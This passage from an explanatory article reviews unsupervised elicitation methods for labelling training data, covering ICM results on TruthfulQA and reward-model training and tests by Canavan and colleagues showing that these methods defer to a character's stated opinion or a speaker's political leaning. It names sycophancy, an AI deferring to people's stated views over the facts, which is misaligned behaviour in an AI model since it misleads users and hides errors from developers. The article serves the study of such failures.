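| Choosing the more helpful and harmless response | – | 65.5 | 68.0 |
| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | 80.5 | – | 79.7 |

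On the last task, human annotators were right only 60% of the time, so the model's labels were much more accurate than theirs. TruthfulQA is the most relevant to shared errors because its questions are meant to attract popular false answers. A pretrained model can apparently distinguish many of these answers from true ones, even though its training text contains both. However, the questions have been public since 2021, and the researchers had no access to Llama's training data to check for the answers.

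The result for helpful and harmless responses is less informative about shared mistakes. That test counted the majority vote of four people as correct, so a method that avoided a common human error would have lost points.

The largest experiment has the same problem. Wen and colleagues used the method to label 5,000 pairs of responses, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. But the scores came from another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus. If that judge had picked up errors from human labels, they would not show up in the scores.

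The method can't teach a preference that the model has no basis for predicting. When the researchers decided that poems mentioning the sun were better, it did no better than chance. More generally, it assumes that the concept the developer wants is the one most natural to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that methods of this type succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that generated the data. Labels that consistently follow a popular misconception can be perfectly coherent, so a model that has learned the misconception may choose them.

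Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, looked for such failures. They tested a method that needs less compute than ICM and had produced labels of similar accuracy, but they did not run ICM itself. They also tested several *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. They trained one probe on trusted labels for an easy task, comparing numbers, hoping it would carry over to harder tasks.

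In the first test, each maths problem came with a correct and a wrong solution, and the prompt included a character who agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Adding odd punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The character's opinion seems to have affected accuracy more than surface details did, which is worrying because deferring to someone's stated view is the same error that produced sycophancy.

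A second test used political statements from a fact-checking website. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. The exceptions were combinations of many probes. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about maths.

Most methods also became poor at telling malicious computer commands from harmless ones when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless. The probe trained on number comparisons, which did not use those examples, did well with a 70-billion-parameter model but poorly with an 8-billion-parameter one. Averaging many probes, or combining trusted labels on easy tasks with unlabelled examples of hard ones, sometimes helped, but no method handled all three challenges reliably.

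Canavan and colleagues warn that these methods could fail without anyone noticing, because developers would most want to use them where there are no trusted answers to check against. Developers could mix some cases with known answers in with the hard ones, including cases where the popular answer is false. But they would then need a small expert-checked sample again, and would have to guess in advance where the shared mistakes are.
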